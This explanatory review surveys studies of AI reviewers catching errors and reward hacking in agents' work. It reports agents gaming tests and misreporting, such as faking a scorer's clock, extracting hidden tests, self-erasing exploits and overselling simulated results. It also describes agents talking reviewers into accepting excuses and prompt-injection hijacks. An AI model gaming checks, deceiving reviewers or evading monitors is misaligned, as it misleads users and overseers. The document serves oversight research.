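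These were among the best runs. Song ran each kind of review three times, and the fresh copies found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs Song combined, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two fresh copies found 30.0% to 42.7%.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

If two reviewers find errors independently, with recalls r_A and r_B, the share that at least one of them finds is

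r_A + r_B − r_A × r_B

For the fresh copy and GPT-5.4, this gives 0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 0.641, or about 96 of the 150 errors. Together they found 85. They had 35 finds and 65 misses in common, compared with about 24 and 54 expected from independent reviewers, so even Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors.

In Song's figures, the lowest combined result for two copies of Claude was 30.0%, or 45 errors. That result must come from the runs that found 37 and 29 errors, because any pair that included the best run would have found at least 56. The two runs therefore found 37 + 29 − 45 = 21 of the same errors, about three times the 7 that chance predicts. For the fresh copy and GPT-5.4, the overlap was about one and a half times what chance predicts.

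An overlap above chance doesn't prove that two reviewers have the same blind spots. Some errors are easy to find, such as a wrong total directly below the figures it adds up, and others would escape almost anyone, so even two reviewers with nothing in common would tend to find and miss the same ones. Comparing one pair of reviewers with another is more informative, since they all faced the same errors.

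Song measured the overlap between reviews with the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number either found. It averaged 52% for two fresh copies of Claude, 46% for a fresh copy and GPT-5.4, and 37% for a fresh copy and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 60% for a fresh copy and a same-session review by Claude. Starting a new conversation apparently did not change which errors Claude noticed, while changing the model did to some extent. Gemini 2.5 Flash also found fewer errors, which can lower the index even without a difference in blind spots.

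### Is the outside reviewer different, or just better?

Replacing one of the copies with GPT-5.4 might have helped because GPT-5.4 differs from Claude or because it is better at finding these errors. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews comes closer to separating these explanations. On the 29 artifacts with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points (range −2.1 to 10.3) could be due to chance.

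Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the mixed pair, even though GPT-5.4 found more errors than the fresh copy when each worked alone. This hints that a different reviewer adds something beyond its individual strength. But a different model is not always a better reviewer than a fresh copy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an F1 of 24% to 27%, was no better. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

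Whether a fresh copy or a different model reviews better may depend on the kind of work. On code, the fresh copy of Claude had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it was given the original request and 29.8% when it wasn't. On technical tutorials, every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude did in any of its reviews. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each category contained only ten artifacts.

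An outside reviewer also has its own gaps in knowledge. By Song's rough keyword count, such gaps caused about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a Claude-related tool or feature as nonexistent.

Song's study used the same Korean artifacts, and 20 of the 30 fresh-copy reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the matching software may have missed some of their correct findings. The software could also count a finding as correct if it pointed to the right line without identifying the error. Song worked alone and did not check the matches by hand. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory. There is no record of which directory that was, so it could have had access to the answer files, although none of its findings mention them.

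The paper also settles how the errors were planted, which the earlier one had left open. According to Song's logs, Claude planted them itself in separate sessions, so the same-session reviewers had not seen them go in.

Song tried to check the main result on real mistakes, using published data from early 2024. In that data, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B looked for errors in their own responses, and Claude 3 Opus reviewed the same responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude changed the share of faulty responses caught by only 0.5 percentage points, with a range from −1.2 to 2.2. This doesn't support the main result, but it doesn't refute it either, because the models are old and the reviewers only had to say whether a response contained an error.

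### A larger comparison

Lu and colleagues compared self-review with review within a model family and across families, using real mistakes made by models. Self-review helped least, review within a family helped somewhat more, and review across families helped most. The models that were best at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

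Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' written solutions were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This agrees with the result of Goel and colleagues, who measured similarity by shared mistakes instead of by text.

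These results probably overstate how much a user would gain by switching to a reviewer from another family. Lu and colleagues kept the reviewer the same and averaged over the models that had done the work, whereas a user has one model doing the work and chooses its reviewer. For a strong reviewer, the other families include many weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot and whose work has more room to improve. Lu and colleagues also define "family" narrowly, counting Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families even though they come from the same company.

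Still, their study and Song's support the same conclusion, and a user who can get only one extra review should probably choose a strong model from another company over a fresh copy. A weak model from another company is a poor substitute. The choice is less clear for code, where Song's fresh copies did at least as well.

It is uncertain whether this also holds for shortcuts. The closest evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label runs by copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude was only slightly more lenient than GPT-5.4, but both judges knew which shortcut to look for. Prasad and colleagues did not test judges that had not been told what the shortcut was, which is when two copies are most likely to miss the same one.

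## How often do AI reviewers catch shortcuts in agents' work?

AI reviewers told to look for cheating have caught about 40% to 90% of the shortcuts agents took in tests. They did best on short programming problems and worst on repairs to large software projects. Most of these shortcuts came from agents trying to finish a task, so the results are more relevant to the question than results on planted errors. But the studies pool results from many agents, and none set out to compare a fresh copy with other reviewers.

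### Two detectors that missed different cases

In the tests of o3 described earlier, METR looked for reward hacking in two ways. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, has open-ended scores, so staff searched for abnormally high ones and read those runs. HCAST, a larger set of tasks, caps every score at 1, so a cheater's score doesn't stand out. On HCAST, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the agents' output, looked for cheating or "hacky" ways to get a high score, and estimated how likely the agent was to have cheated on purpose. People then checked the flagged runs because both methods raised many false alarms.

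METR then tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together they found five real cases. The AI reviewer caught four, including two that the score search missed, and the score search caught three, including one that the reviewer missed.

Four out of five overstates the reviewer's recall, because the reviewer helped to compile the list. The reviewer caught two of the three cases that the score search found without its help, a recall of 67%, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. If the two methods miss cases independently, the best estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, which would mean that both methods missed one case. The total could easily be higher, since both methods probably tend to find the more conspicuous cases.

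Checking only high-scoring runs also misses shortcuts that don't work. When METR's staff read every o3 run in three groups of tasks where high scores had exposed cheating, they found far more attempts to cheat, many of which had failed.

### Tests with known answers

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) labels cheating without anyone having to read the runs. It changes the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. The agent was told to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests conflicted with them, so any solution that passed must have broken the rules.

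Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the transcripts of 193 passing runs on problems that needed a single function and 2,371 on bugs in real open-source projects, where a repair can involve several files. They caught 86–89% of the cheating on the single-function problems. On the open-source bugs, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the reviewers 2,850 runs that had passed the original tests. The share that a reviewer flagged is only an upper limit on its false-positive rate, because most of the flagged runs that the researchers checked did contain cheating. The researchers also told the reviewers to answer "cheating" whenever they were unsure, which should raise recall but also cause more false alarms.

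*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, most of which could be solved honestly. Each problem came in a folder with tests that the agent could read and edit. The reviewer saw only the problem and the final code, much as a fresh instance would in everyday use. The accuracy figures cover two agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.

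GPT-5, one of the reviewers, missed two of the 12 cases that people confirmed as reward hacking and wrongly flagged three of the other 296 solutions. However, people read only the solutions that an AI reviewer or automatic check had flagged, plus a few others as spot checks. A shortcut that got past all these checks would count as honest work, so GPT-5's true detection rate may be lower.

GPT-5 caught every shortcut on problems with sound tests, but the rates Gabor and colleagues report for each agent imply that there were only four. Catching four out of four is compatible with a true recall as low as 40%, so the result is weak evidence for their description of AI reviewers as highly effective on these problems.

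METR (2025) built a larger collection, MALT, to test its own reviewers. It contains 103 runs in which agents, unprompted, tried to get round a task's rules or ignored them, and 1,014 honest runs checked by people. The runs come from 21 models working on software and research tasks. GPT-5 was the best reviewer, with an AUROC of 0.96. With the cut-off set to allow 5% false positives, a rate METR thought its staff could handle, the best recall was 87%.

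METR had found the cheating runs by looking for unusual scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", with some help from AI classifiers. Shortcuts that leave such signs are probably easier for a reviewer to notice too, but METR's reviewers still missed some obvious ones. One agent replaced the scorer's clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave that run a cheating score of 0 out of 10 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

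| Study and tasks | Source of the labels | Reviewer | Reviewer's own model among the workers? | Shortcuts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025: research tasks | People checked flagged runs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 4 of 5 known cases | Very high, no figure |
| Zhong and colleagues: short problems | Passing an impossible test | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 only | 86–89% | Upper limit only |
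| Zhong and colleagues: large projects | Passing an impossible test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes, among eight models | 42–50% | Upper limit only |
| Zhong and colleagues: large projects | Passing an impossible test | Claude Opus 4 | No | 57–65% | Upper limit only |
| Gabor and colleagues: contest problems | People checked flagged solutions | GPT-5 | Yes, one of two models | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 (1%) |
| METR, MALT: software and research tasks | People checked every run used | Best of several models | No separate result | 87% | 5%, by choice |

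### A harder test with invented transcripts

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) covered 54 kinds of shortcut, many more than the other studies, but the shortcuts were fictional. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote conversations between a user and an agent that either cheats or behaves honestly. After three software engineers checked the transcripts, 517 remained, and the agent behaves honestly in 249 of them.

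GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several together. The paper defines this rate as the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting shortcuts and one for spotting honest work, so these figures don't belong in the table. Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set, which makes 45% a very poor result.

When Opus 4.5 reviewed single transcripts that it had written itself, every flag it raised was right, but its recall was extremely poor. This doesn't show that a model can't see its own shortcuts, because Opus 4.5 hadn't taken these shortcuts and had been told to make them hard to notice when it wrote the transcripts. Other models also struggled with the same transcripts. Opus 4.5 improved more than any other model, by 34 points, when it saw ten transcripts at once.

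Deshpande and colleagues also found that three runs of the same model agreed in their verdicts 90.1% of the time on average, while the three best-performing models agreed with one another 90.9% of the time. On this test, a second opinion from the same model differed from the first about as often as one from a different model. Some of the variation between runs may be due to the other transcripts in each group, which the researchers reshuffled every time.

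### How common is cheating on long tasks?

In METR's 2025 tests, o3 cheated roughly 30% of the time on RE-Bench, more than 43 times the 0.7% rate on HCAST mentioned earlier. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench tasks. Those tasks may also have been harder.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, agents cheated in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary, describes these as tasks of eight hours or more and gives "at least 16%".

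Counting attempts to cheat instead of successes can give a much higher rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, flags are more often right where cheating is common. With MALT's 87% recall and 5% false positives, about 11% of flags would be right if 0.7% of runs contained cheating, and about 77% if 16% did. A reviewer that mostly wastes people's time on routine jobs could therefore be worth having on long, difficult ones, if its recall and false-positive rate don't get worse there.

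Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but did not publish a percentage. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

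| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. A reviewer that missed all the cheating would have produced the last estimate, which is more than 20 times the first. METR also warns that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

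Some estimates of how common cheating is come from AI reviewers whose own error rates are unknown. Rogero describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, in which an AI model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. If a reviewer has recall R and false-positive rate F and flags a share q of the work, the true share of shortcuts is

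p = (q − F) / (R − F)

If Cursor's auditor was as accurate as the best reviewer on MALT, the true rate of cheating was about 71%. With a false positive rate of 20%, it would be 64%, so cheating would still be common. Estimates of low rates are much more sensitive to false positives. If a reviewer with 87% recall flags 6% of runs, the true rate is 1.2% if its false positive rate is 5%, and 3.6% if it is 3%. Having people check the flags, as METR does, removes the false positives but doesn't find the cheating that the reviewer missed.

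### What changes the catch rate?

Zhong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that complexity matters, because they used the same reviewers and instructions on short problems and large projects. In a large project, a reviewer has more code to read and more innocent explanations to consider. One agent justified breaking its instructions as "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted this even though its review instructions included a warning about that excuse.

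Task complexity may also affect false alarms. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which people found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs. METR's reviewer and theirs both missed 16.7% of shortcuts, but METR's had a false-positive rate of 4.6%, compared with 1% for theirs. Gabor and colleagues think the difference may be due to METR's more complex tasks.

But complexity can't explain everything, because the best reviewer on MALT caught 87% of the cheating even though the tasks were often harder than contest problems. That reviewer was a stronger model than the Claude reviewers in *ImpossibleBench*, and MALT's shortcuts may have been more blatant.

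Catch rates also depend on what the reviewer knows to look for. All the reviewers in the first table knew they were looking for cheating, and some had a list of typical tricks. None of these studies tried a neutral question, so their rates are probably higher than a user would get from an ordinary review. More detailed instructions don't always help, though. The reviewers in Deshpande and colleagues' study often dismissed a deliberately useless piece of code as poor engineering, even after the researchers gave them a more specific prompt. Seeing five transcripts together instead of one helped more, and made the reviewers much better at identifying the kind of shortcut.

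On MALT, reviewers caught reward hacking about as well without the worker's private reasoning as with it, although few of the cheating runs had visible reasoning. METR thinks this is because the cheating is usually visible in the code itself. Seeing the reasoning helped more in catching agents that deliberately did badly, since a deliberate failure can look like an honest one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes detecting shortcuts that the written reasoning doesn't reveal by measuring how much reasoning the model needed.

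Reviewers may need the record of an agent's actions to catch a shortcut. Secure AI Now describes an agent in METR's assessment that wrote an exploit designed to erase itself after running. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened its stated margin of error so that its answer would not look suspiciously precise. A reviewer that saw only the final files in the first case, or only the final answer in the second, would have no reason to object.

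A reviewer can also miss a shortcut because it lacks a file. The two shortcuts that GPT-5 missed in Gabor and colleagues' study involved a problem with an incorrect test. The reviewer did not have the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one could look like an honest mistake.

None of the reviewers in the first table ran the code themselves, so these studies can't show how much running it would help. The nearest evidence comes from Gabor and colleagues, who kept some tests hidden from the agents and ran them afterwards. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three used partial methods that happened to suit the visible tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more partial solutions, all by Claude, passed the hidden tests too. The hidden tests added little to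 the AI reviewers' verdicts.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as cheating. In Gabor and colleagues' study, GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as strict reward hacking, but 25.3% when partial methods counted too. Some of the problems had tests that rejected correct answers, and an agent that edits such a test could be helping the user. Zhong and colleagues would count the same edit as cheating because their instructions prohibited it.

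Even people with time to read the whole record sometimes disagree. The engineers who checked the invented transcripts reached an agreement of κ = 0.776 on whether a transcript contained a shortcut. One way to address this is to ask narrower questions. In a progress report on incidents involving AI agents, METR (2026) asks separately how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and what it did to avoid detection.

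### How much of this is review by the same model?

Very little of the evidence comes from models reviewing work by another copy of themselves, and the studies don't report those cases separately. Gabor and colleagues' tables do allow a rough reconstruction for GPT-5. Codex, which ran GPT-5, hard-coded answers on five problems. As a reviewer, GPT-5 missed two shortcuts, and both seem to have been on the same problem. Each agent submitted one solution per problem, so one of the missed shortcuts was probably GPT-5's own and the other Claude's. If so, a fresh copy of GPT-5 caught four of the five shortcuts another copy had taken, seeing only the problem and the finished code.

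This comes close to testing the question directly, but the 95% confidence interval for four out of five is 28% to 99%. GPT-5 had also been told to look for reward hacking, and its flags helped determine which solutions people read. Four of the five shortcuts were on problems with faulty tests, where hard-coding an answer was sometimes the only practical way to pass. The result shows that a fresh copy can recognise shortcuts taken by the same model, as Prasad and colleagues' judges also did with more help, but it gives little idea of how often.

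The overall results of the larger studies could hide a serious weakness in same-model review. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed runs from eight workers, one of which was also Sonnet 4. If each worker had supplied an equal share of the cheating runs, Sonnet 4 could have missed every shortcut by its own copies and still caught 50% overall, provided it caught 57% of the rest. It could also have caught its own copies' shortcuts more often than other models'. Zhong and colleagues could find out by splitting their existing results by worker. Ideally, they would compare the same kinds of shortcut, because Claude models mostly edited the tests while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks.

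## Can the first instance's account mislead the reviewer?

A worker's account of what it did can persuade a reviewer to accept work it should reject. Controlled tests have found this with wrong answers and with agents that failed computer tasks. For shortcuts, the best evidence is what Ryan Greenblatt saw while running Claude models on long jobs.

An agent that finishes a long job usually leaves a summary, and often leaves code comments and notes in the project folder. A new instance that reviews the project will read these unless someone removes them, so it can pick up the first agent's conclusions even though it starts without that agent's conversation.

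### What one heavy user saw

In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes using separate instances of Claude, mostly Opus 4.5 and 4.6, to review other instances' work. When he asked for a critical review and told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions, he got a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward cases. On harder work, he repeatedly encountered four problems.

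An agent can launch its own reviewer as a subagent, and Greenblatt found that agents sometimes gave these reviewers soft instructions, which led to much less serious reviews. He tentatively attributes this to a general habit of playing down problems. In the invoice example, the worker might ask the subagent to confirm that the function passes its test, which it does. A user would be more likely to ask whether the function gives the right total for any invoice. The subagent is a fresh instance and could answer either question correctly, so starting a new conversation doesn't protect against a badly chosen question.

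Write-ups also convinced reviewers that the worker had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact type of cheating. Greenblatt's work on exploits, programs that attack a flaw in other software, suggests how this can happen. An exploit may have several steps, and it is normal to simulate some of them while working on the rest. Models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a full success. A reviewer that reads "the exploit works" then has to find out for itself which steps were real. Spelling out what counted as cheating and regularly reviewing the work for it often prevented the worst cases, but not the milder overstatement.

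Reviewers' opinions of a project were also a surprisingly poor guide to its real progress. Greenblatt thinks this is partly because runs that cheat and oversell accomplish less but look better. A few such runs can greatly weaken the correlation between scores and progress. Suppose five honest runs make 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 points of real progress, and the reviewer scores each of them exactly right, so the correlation is 1. If a sixth run cheats, makes 20 points of progress and gets the top score of 95, the correlation drops to about −0.08.

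Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if they hadn't been told to look for it and what type to look for. Reviewers asked to criticise a whole project usually pointed out the cheating, but they often made it sound less serious than it was and gave the worker too much credit for the rest. This is another reason to expect an ordinary review to catch less than the 40% to 90% measured in tests. Users can also warn a reviewer only about tricks they have thought of.

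This is again one practitioner's testimony, without counts. Greenblatt didn't run the same reviews with and without the write-ups, so some of these reviewers may have missed the problem even without reading one. He blames both gullible reviewers and exaggerating workers. Where the problems were worst, he estimates that his tailored reviews and prompts fixed one aspect by about 80% and a related one by about 50%. He thinks a general-purpose set-up would have done less well. He also thought it about 70% likely that, within a year, the behaviour would be much rarer on tasks that were just as demanding for the models of the day.

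He has not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way, and he suspects that trained habits cause most of the misleading write-ups. Deliberate collusion, in which copies of a model knowingly approve each other's bad work, would be a separate problem, and a worker can mislead a reviewer without it.

### Excuses that worked on reviewers

Opus 4.5 often stopped before finishing a large task, so Greenblatt gave it a checklist to complete first. One item was to launch a reviewer to check whether the first instance had followed the instructions. This helped, but when the reviewer pointed out an unfinished item, the first instance often made an excuse. It claimed to be short of time, although there was no time limit, or to have left the item for future work. Sometimes it called the gap a documented limitation that didn't need fixing.

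AI reviewers often accepted such excuses. The worker was much more responsive to a human user who merely hinted that something needed doing.

With each of these excuses, the worker concedes that the item is missing but argues that this is acceptable. The reviewer can't settle that by reading the code, because it would have to know what the user had asked for and whether there was a deadline.

Something similar happened in the asynchronous conversion described earlier, where the program kept using its old functions. The worker called this an "additive approach" that left the old versions in place for "backward compatibility", the same excuse that Claude Opus 4 accepted in *ImpossibleBench*. At other times, when Greenblatt or a reviewer pointed out that an experiment didn't do what he had asked, the worker kept the experiment and justified it in a new way, such as by calling it a control.

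Greenblatt tried to close these loopholes one at a time. The agent had to print that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes printed this when it wasn't true. It treated a limited budget as a reason to finish early. Insisting that it fix problems instead of documenting them helped, though not completely. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good, because the model spent too long on it.

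He eventually took some of the checks away from the worker. Another AI looked at what the worker had and hadn't done, and a new worker with an empty context took over the remaining work. This often helped, perhaps partly because the original worker had less opportunity to argue.

### The same work with and without an explanation

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether an LLM judge does better when it can read the reasoning behind an answer to a factual question or mathematics problem. Weak judges often accepted a wrong answer if fluent reasoning came with it. Strong judges could make some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked good misled them too. In controlled experiments, both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning affected the verdict.

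So an explanation can help a capable reviewer as well as mislead it. A false statement in the reasoning is a reason to doubt the answer, and a reviewer that sees only the answer can't find that statement.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two agents that succeeded about equally often, one of which had instructions to sound confident and treat any problem as minor. If a web page was slow, for example, the agent might remark that this shouldn't stop it. An AI judge read each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots and decided whether it had succeeded. The confident agent's judged success rate was 19.6 percentage points above its true rate when GLM-4.1V was the judge, and 22.9 points above it when GPT-4o was.

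Telling an agent to sound confident may also change what it does. *Gaming the Judge* therefore then uses a stricter design that keeps the actions and screenshots the same and changes only the reasoning. Even so, the experimenters had asked for the overconfidence, whereas Greenblatt's workers oversold their work without being told to.

Song mentions a small pilot that resembles Greenblatt's set-up more closely. It used a worker, a verifier and a director, all running on one model. The later stages could see the earlier ones' conclusions and always agreed with them. The pilot comes from one of Song's earlier reports, which has not been peer-reviewed, and Song doesn't rely on its conclusions.

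None of these experiments involved shortcuts. METR's MALT collection does include them, and there, seeing the worker's private reasoning made little difference to catching reward hacking. METR attributes this to the cheating being visible in the code. If that is right, an explanation should be most misleading when the reviewer can't tell from the work itself whether the worker cheated. For example, if the worker invented an experimental result, the reviewer may have only a confident description of the experiment to go on.

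### What should the reviewer get?

Withholding the worker's account keeps its excuses from the reviewer, but can also withhold information the reviewer needs. Suppose the worker that left refunds out of the invoice function wrote in its summary that they belonged in a later version.

| What the reviewer gets | What it can tell |
|---|---|
| The code | The function totals invoices, and nothing suggests that refunds are missing |
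| The code and the worker's summary | Refunds are missing, apparently because someone decided to add them later |
| The code and the user's messages | The user asked for refunds and never agreed to postpone them |

In this case the user's messages are enough, but the worker may have a good reason that the user never mentioned. If it had discovered that the company's payment system already handles refunds, a reviewer without that explanation would raise a false alarm. Sharing the explanation would prevent this, but only a reviewer that checks the payment system can tell the good reason from an invented one.

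The request can also influence a reviewer. A reviewer that knows what the code is supposed to do may check the requirements one by one and pay less attention to everything else. Song's October 2026 study is weak evidence for this. Each of the three outside reviewers looked for planted errors both with the original request and with the artifact alone.

| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 without it | Change (points) | Change if failed sessions count as zero |
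|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

Without the request, all three reviewers found a slightly larger share of the planted errors, but a slightly smaller share of their findings matched a planted error. Song suggests that reviewers who can't compare the work with its requirements have to judge it on its own merits and so notice contradictions they would otherwise overlook.

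The changes are too small to support much of a theory. Song did not test whether they were statistically significant, and they are far smaller than the 13-point swings between runs of the fresh Claude reviewer. Eight of the 14 failed sessions came from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reviews without the request, and counting them as reviews that found nothing reduces that model's gain from 3.0 points to 0.9.

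The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the request. Reviewers who received the request learned that an AI had produced the work, while the other instructions only asked reviewers to verify a piece of code, a document or a script.

Song withheld only the user's request. No outside reviewer saw an explanation from the worker in either condition, so the study can't show whether removing one would help. There is still a much stronger case for including the request than for leaving it out when the aim is to catch undisclosed omissions such as the missing refunds.

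### How AI developers separate the two roles

In a 2026 post on agents that build whole applications, an engineer at Anthropic describes splitting the work between a generator, which writes the program, and an evaluator, which tests it. Agents asked to evaluate their own work confidently praised it, even when it was obviously mediocre. Separating the roles helped, although the evaluator still tended to be generous. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

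In early runs the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. So a reviewer can come up with its own excuses for problems even without the worker's account. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its instructions. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable, although it still missed some bugs.

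The evaluator could also click through the finished program as a user would. In a music program, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. This is very close to a shortcut, and a reviewer that trusted a list of features would have missed it. Anthropic's post gives no catch rate for the evaluator. In one comparison, a run with the full set-up cost over 20 times as much as a run with a single agent.

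In an early version of the system, the two agents agreed on the criteria for finishing each stage (27 for one stage) before work on it began. The evaluator therefore heard the generator's view of the task before the generator knew which parts it would find difficult. That probably leaves less room for excuses than an explanation written afterwards, though the engineer didn't test this separately.

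Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter separation. In auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether the coding agent may take a risky action, such as deleting files outside the project. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something.

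Anthropic tried other combinations on a set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

- With the agent's messages and the output of its commands added, the classifier did worse. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.
- With only the commands, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

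This is the trade-off from the invoice example in a working product, and Anthropic settled on the user's messages plus the commands. Anthropic doesn't say how large the differences were. It also describes adding the agent's messages and the command output together, so the agent's messages may not have caused the harm.

The finished system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding the agent's explanations can't fix these errors, because they come from misinterpreting the user's request.

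More information can help the reviewer if it doesn't depend on the agent's word. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a round of improvements. The main improvement was giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous, so its design is not entirely suited to catching shortcuts. Anthropic removes command output from the classifier's input mainly because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. But a reviewer looking for shortcuts probably needs that output to check a claim that the tests passed, even if it doesn't see the agent's commentary.

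OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would take Codex outside its restricted working area. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this reviewer is also a Codex agent and reads a compact transcript of the session.

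An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned tested both designs against attacks that used hostile text to try to hijack the agents. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer and never against three Claude models in auto mode. This difference comes mostly from the models, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode. The evaluation also tested only attacks from outside, so it provides little evidence about which reviewer a worker could more easily mislead.

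### When the artifact is itself an account

A user can separate a program from the worker's description of it, but can't do this with a research report, because the report is the worker's description of what it found.

In *Outcomes*, a guide to one of Anthropic's tools, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) address this by making the reviewer consult the sources. The reviewer, or grader, is a fresh instance with the same model and tools as the writer. It receives the report and a rubric (a list of criteria), but not the writer's reasoning. Nowicki and Bhat warn that, even so, the usual failure is "a grader that approves everything". If the rubric requires only that the report cover a topic, the grader can skim the text, find a paragraph on the topic and pass it. They recommend criteria that force the grader to produce evidence, for example by opening every cited page and searching for the quotation.

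Their example is a short report on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric required a charging company's profit or loss, taken from an annual or quarterly report filed with the US financial regulator. The first draft cited a news site. After the grader rejected it, the writer cited a document on the regulator's website, which looked right but was a press release the company had filed. The grader rejected that too, and the third version passed.

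Here a fresh copy caught a weak substitute in another copy's work, though not necessarily a deliberate one. The grader had a good deal of help because the rubric specifically ruled out press releases. As with Greenblatt's reviewers, it is doubtful whether the grader would have objected without that line.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that this tool raised the success rate on tasks by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The rubric, the repeated attempts and the separate grader could all have contributed. To measure the effect of hiding the writer's reasoning, Anthropic would have to compare this grader with one that had the same rubric but could also read the reasoning.

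## What happens when the reviewer's verdict approves work or trains the model?

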